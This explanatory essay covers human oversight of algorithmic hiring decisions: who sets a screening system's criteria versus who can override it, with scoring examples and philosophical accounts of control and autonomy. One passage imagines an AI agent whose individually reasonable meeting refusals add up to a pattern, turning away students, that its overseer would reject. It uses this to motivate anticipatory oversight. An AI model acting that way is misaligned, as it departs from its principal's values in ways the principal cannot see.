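# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions and who sets their criteria

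## Overriding a decision and setting its criteria

Human oversight of algorithmic decisions is the practice of assigning people to monitor software that scores, ranks or classifies other people, and to correct its errors. Employers use such software to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, child protection agencies to decide which reports need a visit, and hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse. In most of these settings, a person formally makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including recruitment software.

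Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the software, and another, the deployer, such as an employer or a court, uses it to make decisions about people. The reviewer sees the output for a given case and may accept or replace it. Override power is the authority and practical ability to replace the output in that case.

A recruiter can have full power to overrule the software and still have had no part in deciding what makes a good applicant. Someone at another company may have decided that months earlier. The question is whether the person who can overrule the software also controls the standards it uses to sort people, or adopts them from the software, its designers or the employer. As a working definition, a person authors a standard to the extent that they knowingly chose or endorsed it and could change it in a way that affects later decisions. An employer who picked "length of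 stay" from a vendor's menu has some authorship, while a recruiter who never saw the menu has hardly any.

### Criteria, estimate and verdict

Suppose an employer wants skilled staff who will stay. Its software scores each applicant out of 100 for skill and for predicted retention, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results.

| Candidate | Skill | Predicted retention | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
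|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 66 | 74 |
| C | 75 | 65 | 72 | 68 |

The applicants and their scores for skill and retention stay the same, but the ranking changes with the weights. A comes first when skill has the heavier weight, but drops to last, with B first, when retention does. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, C wins with 71 points, ahead of A with 70 and B with 68.

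The evaluative criteria are the standards that determine what counts for or against a case, how much each consideration weighs, and where the cut-off lies. Under the criteria in the example, only skill and retention count, each with a set weight. The estimate measures a particular person against those criteria, as with A's scores of 90 and 40. The verdict is what happens to the person, which in A's case is getting the interview.

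Economists draw a similar distinction between prediction and judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, describe a decision as the choice of an action whose payoff depends on an unknown state of the world. Prediction reduces uncertainty about that state, while judgment, as they use the term, means working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. A bank may know that a card payment has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent and still not know whether to block it, because that depends on how much worse it is to allow a fraudulent payment than to block a legitimate one. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that only people can exercise this kind of judgment. That assumption looks weaker now that recruiters ask language models to draft job qualifications and interview rubrics, a practice that Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) documented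 through interviews in *Resume-ing Control*.

An override changes the decision in a single case. Suppose the second set of weights is in force and B leads with 74, but the recruiter picks A. The recruiter may know that A has just moved close to the office and think A's retention score should be 70. That would raise A's total to 76, ahead of B under the employer's own weights, so the recruiter has accepted the criteria and corrected an estimate. Or the recruiter may think retention counts for too much, which is a disagreement with the criteria. A log that records only the replacement of B by A doesn't show which reason applied. In either case, the next applicant with A's scores will still get a total of 55.

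An override affects later cases only if someone corrects the data, changes the weights or retrains the model on the reviewers' choices. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In systemic oversight, people watch many cases and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. The same person could do both, but in large organisations the two tasks often fall to different people. A criterion affects everyone who applies, whereas a single decision affects only one applicant. For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an organisation that introduces a predictive model has in effect changed its policy,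 however much discretion it leaves to staff.

### Where criteria enter a hiring system

In the example, someone entered the weights by hand. Many screening systems instead learn their weights from data, so people choose the criteria at earlier steps.

The earliest decision is the choice of target variable, the outcome that the model is to predict. An employer wants "good" employees, but a model needs a measured outcome. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the case of a firm that wants personable sales staff, finds personality hard to measure, and settles for predicted sales figures. The sales figure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm cares about. The model then ranks people by expected sales, and an applicant who would have kept the team together gets no credit for it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) also includes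 in this step the decisions about which inputs to use and which population the predictions are to cover.

A model's criteria also depend on its training labels, which mark past examples as successes or failures. These labels can carry old prejudice. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that if an employer consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges, the model learns to reject them too, even though nobody wrote that rule. Testing may not reveal the problem, as Passi and Barocas point out, because the test cases usually carry labels from the same source. Pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games, used at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role as positive examples. Choosing those people was the employer's main influence on the model, according to Bommasani, Bana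 and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

Inputs are the facts about an applicant that the model may use. Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv left distance out because an address can correlate with race in segregated cities. Other companies kept it. Whether to include distance is a choice of criteria, and a recruiter looking at the final score would not see which choice was made. Cost also affects which inputs are used. A university's reputation is free to look up but may reveal little about skill, while better evidence costs money to collect.

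The fitting procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the labels, so no one decides how many points a fast reaction time in a game is worth. People still set weights when a system combines several predictions, as in the skill and retention example, or when a developer adds a constraint, such as a limit on how far selection rates may differ between groups.

The threshold is the score at which the recommended treatment changes. Setting it requires a value judgment, even though it looks like a technical setting. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is suitable, *b* the benefit of interviewing a suitable applicant and *c* the cost of interviewing an unsuitable one. An interview is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If benefit and cost are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the benefit is four times the cost,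 it falls to 0.2. Whether applicants between 0.2 and 0.5 are interviewed therefore depends on a valuation that data about applicants cannot supply. This valuation is judgment in Agrawal and colleagues' sense, and the threshold that reflects it is often set in a configuration file.

Many employers set the length of the shortlist instead of, or as well as, a fixed cutoff score. The score an applicant needs then depends on who else applies, so someone who would make the list in a month with few applications can miss it in a busier one.

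The order in which a screen lists candidates can affect who is chosen, even when the scores are sound. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the human resources staff of a large European company, who aimed to spend about a minute on each candidate. Some read the whole pool. Others stopped once they had enough people who met the basic requirements, so the sorting order, which might be alphabetical by surname, could decide who got through. With the first set of weights and a minimum of 65, all three candidates pass. If there is one place and the recruiter stops at the first adequate file, the place goes to whoever is listed first. If the list is alphabetical, surname becomes a criterion even if nobody at the company believes it matters. The company's practice motivated the paper's model, but the findings about tired reviewers and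 fairness come from simulations.

Arrangements for human oversight also differ in their default, which is what happens if nobody acts. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system's decisions take effect automatically while a person monitors them and may step in. If a reviewer leaves ten files unread, those cases are still pending under the first arrangement, but the decisions have already taken effect under the second.

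### A veto over twenty applicants

A single hiring process can mix these arrangements. Suppose 200 people apply, the software ranks them, and the recruiter sees the top 20. No one on that list gets an interview until the recruiter agrees, so those 20 decisions have a human in the loop. The other 180 applicants are rejected without anyone reviewing the decision.

The recruiter may veto any or all of the 20 but cannot reverse the 180 rejections. If there are two jobs to fill, the 200 applicants form 19,900 possible pairs, and the recruiter can choose among 190. The recruiter also has little chance to notice a disagreement about criteria. Candidate A scores 55 under the weights that favour retention and may well be among the 180, in which case a recruiter who would have ranked skill higher never sees the application that would have prompted an objection.

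A pool of 200 is not unusual. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, analysed nearly 800,000 applications to more than 3,600 job postings at eight technology firms, or roughly 220 per posting. High-volume employers see far larger pools. The pymetrics positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied received 2,404 applications on average, and the models did not recommend 41.8 percent, or roughly a thousand people per position. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as equivalent to rejection because nobody could read so many files, but they are inferring this, as the dataset holds only the recommendations and not what employers did next. A low ranking is less decisive in smaller pools, where earlier work that they cite found that applicants from the bottom half reached the shortlist 18 to 31 percent of the time. Still, Rieke and Bogen (2018) observed in *Help Wanted*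 that predictive hiring tools seldom make the final offer and often automate the rejections.

At the Danish job site Jobindex, by contrast, recruiters analyse the job advertisement, assess the software's recommendations and add candidates from their own manual searches, which is why *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) classes the process as human-in-the-loop. A manual search can reach one of the 180. When a person gets involved therefore matters as much as whether one does. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for compliance with the AI Act, includes the question of whether oversight happens after each critical step or only at the end.

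A recruiter may not use the power to disagree, even over the 20 visible applicants, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of one's own attention and judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that a process is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Automation bias is a separate problem from missing authorship. A recruiter who carefully rechecks every skill score is free of the bias but may still be applying weights that someone else chose.

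### Three answers to test

Many reviewers think that being able to override a decision is enough. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI, and most felt that the decisions were theirs. One described moving applicants approved by a bot to interview "almost blindly", but still felt in control because they were the person responsible and gave the bot its instructions. A serious argument supports this feeling. People often take advice based on other people's standards, and a manager who reads a consultant's ranking and remains free to ignore it has not handed over the decision. But the argument holds only if reviewers see the cases that matter and depart from the recommendation when their own standards differ.

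Others argue that the power to override is not enough, because it comes too late and works one case at a time. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of recruitment because it drafts the rubrics and summarises the interviews that people then use to decide. Their research interviews show how this can happen, but not how often it changes who gets hired, because they rely on the recollections of a small group who already used the tools. Philosophers make the same point with the idea of meaningful human control, which requires more than a power to intervene.

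Others would say that the reviewer should not set the criteria. If each recruiter chose the weights, one would hire A and the next would hire B from the same two applicants. Barocas and Selbst, despite their warnings, grant that formal procedures can leave less room for individual bias, and some of the recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* had fallen back on "vibe checks" and gut feeling where they no longer trusted polished applications. On this view, the employer, the legislature or the people being judged should set the criteria, and the reviewer's job is to catch bad estimates. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist who reads the scan or someone further along the chain should weigh a needless biopsy against a missed tumour. But barring the reviewer from setting the criteria does not by itself assign the task to anyone else. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate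 data science team and found that its members negotiated what the model should predict as they worked, seldom explicitly considering the ethics of the choice.

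## Whether the power to override amounts to control

A recruiter who rarely overrules the software may still feel in control, because they would have stopped any shortlist they objected to. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this virtual control, meaning that a person controls an outcome if they would have stepped in had it gone against their wishes. A rider can let the horse choose every turn and still be in charge, provided the rider is watching and would pull the reins at a wrong turn.

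Unused power can matter a great deal. Prospect's *Just freedom*, a magazine article on Pettit's ideas, gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has enormous power over her but denies her nothing. Pettit holds that Nora is still not free, because she remains subject to his power. If a power that Torvald never uses can make Nora unfree, a veto that a recruiter never uses may matter too.

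### Fifty rankings accepted in a row

Suppose a recruiter handles 50 vacancies and accepts the software's ranking each time. Whether the recruiter had virtual control depends on what they would have done with a ranking they disliked, which the log of acceptances doesn't show. Let *r* be the share of rankings that the recruiter would reject after a careful look, and *q* the chance that they look carefully enough to notice such a ranking. If the cases are independent, the probability of 50 acceptances in a row is (1 − *rq*)⁵⁰. If the recruiter would reject one ranking in 50 and always looks carefully, there is still a 36 percent chance that they accept all 50. A recruiter who clicks without reading would produce the same log every time. If *r* were one in ten, a fully attentive recruiter would accept all 50 only about once in 200 tries, so the log would be strong evidence of inattention. But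 estimating *r* requires having the recruiter judge some applications without seeing the ranking.

There is a deeper difficulty with the word "wishes". A recruiter who has learned from the rankings what a good applicant looks like will seldom find a ranking objectionable. Nothing goes against their wishes, so they pass Pettit's test easily, even though the software supplied the wishes. (Whether criteria picked up in this way can become a person's own is a separate question.)

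Virtual control also extends only to what the recruiter can see and act on. If the screen in the earlier example shows skill and retention separately, the recruiter could recalculate the totals for the 20 visible applicants with skill weighted at 0.7 and reorder the list by hand, for all 50 vacancies. The recruiter would then be applying their own criterion, but only to applicants the employer's weights had already selected. The recruiter has virtual control over the weights themselves only if an objection would get them changed.

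Several people can have virtual control over the same shortlist. For example, a head of recruitment has virtual control over the recruiter if they read the monthly figures and would call in anyone who overrode more than five rankings in 50. Pettit's test identifies who could have stopped an outcome, but that person may not have set the standard behind it.

### An intervener who never acts

Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes an intervener, Black, who stands ready in the same way. Black wants Jones to do something and will force the decision if Jones is about to choose otherwise. Jones doesn't know this and decides to do it on his own, so Black never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible for the act even though he could not have avoided it.

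Black has virtual control over what Jones does, but anyone explaining why Jones did it would cite Jones's reasons and could leave Black out. A recruiter who could override any of 50 rankings but never does is in a similar position. Candidate B leads with 74 points because someone gave retention a weight of 0.7, and the recruiter's readiness to object isn't part of that explanation. The parallel is inexact because software has no reasons of its own, so Jones's counterpart is whoever chose the weights. Black also wanted one particular act, while the recruiter only rules out rankings they dislike. Still, the example shows that someone can guarantee an outcome without shaping it.

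The recruiter can also be in Jones's position. Suppose the head of recruitment would reverse any override, and the recruiter, unaware of this, reads the files for all 50 vacancies and agrees with every ranking. The veto would have no effect, but the 50 judgments are still the recruiter's, and if Frankfurt is right the recruiter can be responsible for them. Critics such as David Widerker have asked how Black could know in time what Jones would choose unless something had already determined the choice. Supposing that the choice was determined would assume part of what is in dispute. The recruiter example avoids that problem but supports Frankfurt's view less strongly, since the recruiter could at least have tried to override a ranking.

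In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. In their example, a learner driver, Sally, steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally therefore lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go one way or the other, but she has guidance control, because the car turns right through her own steering.

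*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes two requirements for guidance control. First, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would change the action in a wide enough range of circumstances. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means the person sees that their decisions affect the world and that others may hold them accountable for those effects, and has evidence for both beliefs. The person need not be able to bring about a different action. Asking what would happen in other circumstances is only a way to learn about the actual process.

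Two hypothetical recruiters each have a working override button and have accepted 50 shortlists. One reads the leading applications against the job description, and the other approves each list within seconds. Both have regulative control over the shortlists. If the next list included an applicant with a forged licence, only the careful recruiter would react, so only that recruiter has guidance control over the individual judgments. The hasty recruiter is still responsible for the policy of relying on the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't then blame the coin. Neither recruiter has guidance control over the software's weights, which both take as given.

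### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should have enough control over automated systems to be fairly held responsible for what those systems do. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on guidance control to explain the idea. They count the software, its operators and its interfaces as parts of one decision-making system, and they propose two necessary conditions for control over it.

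The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the effects. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false and would still believe it in other situations where it was true. Similarly, a system under meaningful control must respond to changes in both the facts and people's reasons. For example, an applicant's skill score should fall if their skill were lower, and the ranking should change if the employer had good reason to stop caring about retention.

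Good results are not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies and did well on new pictures. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A hiring model could fail the same way if most of the successful staff in its training data came from one office and it learned to recognise traces of that office. Fifty sensible rankings would not reveal the fault if all the vacancies were at that office.

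The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no individual meets both requirements. In hiring, a vendor's engineer may know that the retention score is unreliable for people changing careers but assume that the employer checks for this, while the recruiter feels responsible for every shortlist but believes the score works for everyone. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

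Tracing can also lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to operators, who must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and to designers, who must make that check feasible. A recruiter would have to ask, before the first of the 50 vacancies, whether the software shows the rejected applications and where its scores tend to fail. Asking these questions gives the recruiter the understanding of the criteria that tracing requires, but no part in choosing them.

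### Whose reasons the system follows

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful control without following its operator's reasons, if it follows the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others in the chain. They also accept that those reasons may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of the weapon. By the same logic, an employer who deliberately sets up software to reject older applicants has meaningful control of the software.

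Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons on a scale by their distance from the action. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes an example in which a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the highway, but also because the driver wants to get home, sleep well and do a good job the next day. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, close to the action in time and simple in content, while the plan to get home safely is more distal.

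A hiring system can track a recruiter's proximal reasons but miss the organisation's distal ones. Suppose a recruiter wants each post filled by Friday, and the software moves applicants who can start on Monday to the top. The organisation has committed itself to hiring people returning from a career break, but few of them can start within days. Over 50 shortlists, each of which suits the recruiter and is easy to defend on its own, the system leaves out nearly everyone the organisation had promised to consider.

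The reverse happens when the employer has decided that staff turnover is its worst problem. A recruiter filling a difficult post wants Candidate A for A's skill, but the software follows the employer's reasons over the recruiter's and keeps ranking Candidate B first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly hold that self-driving cars should obey the traffic rules society has set and may ignore an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. The recruiter's frustration therefore does not show that human control has failed, though the employer holds that control.

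Critics object that the concept of meaningful human control is too open to settle much. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) report complaints in *Meaningful human control* that it is ill-defined, ignores the setting in which people use a system and gives designers no concrete guidance. Liu and Xu found no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply, in effect, that the openness is deliberate because a car and a care robot should respond to different people and different norms. Designers therefore have to identify the relevant people and reasons before they can apply the condition.

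Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make this practical, using an imagined employer that screens video interviews. Its software scores applicants' faces, words and tone of voice after being trained on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets the pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants learn how the software arrives at a score. Designers would first have to spell out the moral considerations at stake, such as the employer's interest in reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in controlling how they present themselves. No one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say but merely signs off the recommendations has more authority than ability to use it.

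These additions make it easier to see when a particular person lacks control. They don't settle a dispute between a recruiter who favours skill and an employer who favours retention, because both sets of reasons are human and relevant.

Veluwenkamp objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. An employer may mark down applicants with long commutes because it believes they leave sooner. If distant staff at that company stay as long as everyone else, the employer has a motivating reason but no normative one, and software that applies its belief rejects people without good reason. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's ground responsibility in the ability to respond to good reasons. A person driven by addiction has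 motives but lacks that ability.

This correction creates a problem under moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, that treat every moral reason as agent-neutral, that is, as a reason for anyone in a position to act on it. If such a theory is right, no set of reasons belongs to the recruiter rather than the developer, so knowing which reasons a system tracks won't show who controls it. Veluwenkamp considers denying that all reasons are agent-neutral, or going back to motivating reasons, but prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

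Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that reasons become attached to particular people through their roles. For example, a supervisor has a reason to make time for their own students that a stranger doesn't share, even if mentoring is good for everyone. This answer works where roles are clear, and they limit their claim to such cases. It is awkward in hiring, because the employer largely defines the recruiter's role, which includes applying the employer's criteria.

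### An effective reviewer with no say in the criteria

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be mainly the reduction of risk. They consider a reviewer effective if and only if the reviewer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On their account, the first three are enough to make the reviewer morally responsible. A recruiter who has never set a criterion could meet all four conditions.

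| Condition | What it requires | How the recruiter could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can replace anyone on the shortlist, and the change stands |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | Sees both scores and knows where each tends to fail |
| Self-control | Being able to choose any available course and carry it through | Is rested and has enough time for each list |
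| Fitting intentions | Wanting to do what the role calls for | Wants to catch mistaken or unfair rankings |

An example from Sterz and colleagues supports this reading. For software that assesses university applications, they think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard an output and report possible problems to the provider. Such a reviewer could keep catching wrong estimates without ever changing the criteria.

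The answer changes when the risk lies in a criterion. Suppose the heavy weight on retention shuts out people who have cared for relatives, because their work histories have gaps. The recruiter can help the carers among the 20 visible applicants but not those among the other 180. Causal power over a risk requires being able to affect the relevant part of the world, so the recruiter lacks it here, however alert and well-meaning they are. To have it, they would need to be able to change the weight, or to make a complaint that reliably led someone else to change it. Under the working definition used here, a recruiter who had that power, understood the weight and knowingly left it in place would be one of its authors.

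Fitting intentions also depend on the role. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict, and the manager may not intend what an overseer should. Calling those people "less suitable" already assumes the criteria in dispute.

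Their practical advice shows how easily criteria can enter the oversight itself. They suggest that a tool could pick out applicants whom the software has obviously assessed fairly, so that the reviewer has fewer cases to check. Whoever defined fairness for that tool would then decide which cases the reviewer sees. They also warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let doubtful outputs stand. Some of the 50 acceptances could have been made to avoid paperwork.

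Sterz and colleagues admit that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, and defend them by arguing that different settings need different degrees of knowledge and power. The vagueness is reasonable in a general definition, but it lets an employer call its reviewers effective without saying which risks they can reduce.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. A human in the loop is constitutive of the decision, because the process has to pass through them, while a human on the loop is corrective, because they can redirect the process. An older scale of automation puts software that acts once a person approves just one level below software that acts unless a person vetoes in time, but for Baum and Laux, the person's causal role changes in kind between those two levels.

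If each ranking needs the recruiter's signature, the recruiter was a necessary cause of all 50 acceptances, however routine the signing, but caused none of them if rankings take effect after an hour unless someone objects. Baum and Laux add that watching without intervening still has value, because the recruiter would have objected to a faulty ranking. This is close to Pettit's virtual control, and it depends on the recruiter being prepared to act. They don't count a person who approves everything without judgment as an overseer. A required signature can make someone necessary to a decision even if they have never seen the standards behind it.

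Baum and Laux also separate people who judge alongside a system from people who judge through it. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and can override its alerts. After long use, the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger depends on the system's models, even when the clinician overrides an alert. Baum and Laux offer this as an illustration and don't report how often it happens. If it happened to the recruiter, an override would still change the shortlist but would no longer be an independent check on the criteria.

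Corrective involvement includes the real-time and systemic oversight described earlier. Baum and Laux add anticipatory involvement, in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. They class a choice as design if nobody can revisit it while the system is in use. An employer who sets the retention weight and reconsiders it every quarter has anticipatory involvement, whereas a vendor who fixed the weight permanently in the product made a design choice.

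### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues develop anticipatory oversight for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. They imagine a research leader whose agent sorts messages and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Reviewing only the totals would be too crude, but approving each step would defeat the purpose of having the agent. In one week, the agent has a good reason for each refusal considered alone, yet most of the refusals are to students who asked for supervision at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but couldn't see it from any single refusal.

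The remedy Baum and colleagues propose is a "normative agenda", a written and revisable statement of the terms on which the agent acts. It sets out the task's purposes, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations that should guide unclear cases, and when the agent must hand a case back to a person. The leader writes the agenda, lets the agent work, inspects the resulting pattern of actions and revises the agenda before the next round. The system must be able to represent reasons together with their exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and take up revisions promptly and reliably. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using any high-risk agent that can't meet these demands.

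This arrangement comes closer than any other discussed here to letting the overseer set the criteria. A recruiter who wrote a hiring agent's agenda could state how much retention matters, notice after 50 vacancies that carers returning to work had disappeared from the shortlists, and change the agenda for the next vacancy.

Baum and colleagues consider the objection that agendas and inspection records could satisfy an auditor without changing anything. They reply that empty ritual is easier to detect when the agenda contains real reasons and inspections look at whole patterns, but they concede that neither prevents it. The work also takes time and attention that an unsupported person may not have. Their account is philosophical and relies on the imagined example of a research leader, so it can't show whether busy staff would keep up the practice.

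They also acknowledge that whoever writes the agenda may be working within an employer's policy, a funder's terms or a regulation, so the agenda partly reproduces constraints someone else wrote. Liu and Xu distinguish the power to define a system's goals from final authority over its decisions, and an agenda can leave these with different people. If company policy fixes the retention weight at 0.7, the recruiter can specify when the agent asks for help and which applications it sets aside for a second look, but Candidate A will still score 55.

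## When inherited criteria become a person's own

Every recruiter works with criteria that someone else chose. Discrimination law rules out some considerations, a job description lists others, and a first manager teaches a new recruiter what a promising application looks like. People still regard recruiters as having their own standards. If taking criteria from a law or a manager is harmless, taking them from software may be too.

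Much of this objection is right. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) calls it naive to suppose that people's values have no social origin. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, then spent years finding out what moved him in the music, and suspects that she would have been disappointed if his taste had ended up identical to hers. People can treat an inherited value as a starting point and adapt it, or they can use it exactly as supplied.

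Software makes inherited criteria harder to adapt. A recruiter whose mentor prized "initiative" can ask what the word covers and decide that it includes running a household as well as running a club. If the screen instead shows each applicant's "fit score", a single number computed by a vendor's model, the recruiter can ignore the number but can't reinterpret it. Nguyen compares this position to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where the user consents but can only take or leave the whole package. The vendor can also change the standard by retraining the model overnight. Legislatures publish such changes, but a vendor may not, so a recruiter who still trusts scores above 80 may be applying a new standard without knowing it.

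These are differences of degree, since some job descriptions are just as rigid and an employer could let recruiters adjust the score. So a criterion's source doesn't determine whether it is a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* calls the line between influences that undermine self-government and those that merely play a part in it "extremely elusive", though philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government. A harder case is a recruiter who, after two years of working with fit scores, simply means "high fit score" by "strong applicant".

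### Endorsing the score

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* makes ownership of a desire depend on reflection. Course notes from Pomona College explain its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move the person to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want that desire to move him to act, and he can say that the force moving him is not his own. A wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should move him. A willing addict is delighted with his craving.

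Recruiters could relate to the fit score in any of these ways. One keeps ranking by it out of habit and wishes they didn't. Another has never wondered whether they want to rank by it. A recruiter who has thought about it and wants the score to guide them resembles the willing addict. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though his craving would have made him take it anyway. By the same reasoning, the willing recruiter acts of their own free will when they rank by the score, even if two years of habit would have made them do it anyway.

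A person's approval of a criterion may itself come from outside influence. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objects that higher-order desires may result from indoctrination or manipulation. In hiring, scores can shape a recruiter's approval without anyone intending it. A recruiter who asks whether the score picks good people will compare it with their own idea of a good applicant, which two years of scores have shaped. Reflecting on that idea may not help, because the scores may also have shaped the judgment they reach. Gary Watson complained in 1975 that it was arbitrary to end this regress by declaring a "decisive commitment". Frankfurt later conceded that his account of such commitment was "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

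A recruiter also needs to know what they are endorsing. If they don't know that the score counts commuting distance, they have approved little more than the score's name.

### How the recruiter acquired it

John Christman added a historical component to theories like Frankfurt's, as Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default*. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, factors that inhibit self-reflection do not explain the lack of resistance. Third, the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

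This test allows for the fact that everyone inherits criteria, because a criterion can come from any source if the person adopted it under the right conditions. Suppose an employer shows one recruiter what goes into the fit score and which good hires it missed, and the recruiter adopts it after a month of argument. A colleague picks up the same standard while clearing 50 vacancies at a minute per application. The two now rank applicants identically, but only the recruiter who argued about the score clearly meets Christman's conditions. Whether the colleague meets them depends on what they would have thought if they had paid attention, and that could vary with who explained the score and how tired the colleague was that day. If time pressure counts as inhibiting reflection, much of what junior doctors and lawyers learn on the job also fails the test.

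In his later book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele imagines two philosophers with the same values. Ann developed hers over the years, while brainwashers implanted Beth's without her knowledge. Mele thinks Beth lacks autonomy with respect to these values because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. The hurried colleague is better placed than Beth, since nobody bypassed their judgment, although they had little time to use it.

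Mele also points out that Christman's rationality condition covers only past reflection. A recruiter might have sensibly adopted the fit score when staff turnover was the employer's worst problem, and still rank candidates by it years after that problem has gone. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

### Whether the recruiter could revise it

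Some philosophers treat openness to revision as central to autonomy. Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes a view on which people are autonomous only if they can correct their values using objective or fully reasonable standards. It also describes a rival view, on which any values are compatible with autonomy if the person accepts them on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes Bernard Berofsky, who finds broad support in psychology for the idea that some inner states undermine autonomy by "persisting in a way that removes them from experiential review".

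Experiential review is difficult in hiring. The recruiter sees how high-scoring applicants turn out because the employer hired them, but rarely learns how the others would have done. If 90 percent of the hires do well, the score looks trustworthy, yet low-scoring applicants might have done equally well. Even a recruiter who is ready to change their mind may therefore never come across a reason to. An employer could provide the missing evidence by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random and reporting the results to the recruiter.

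Revising one's own idea of merit also doesn't change the software. A recruiter can therefore fully endorse a criterion after careful reflection and still not be its author, because authorship requires the power to change later decisions.

### Value capture

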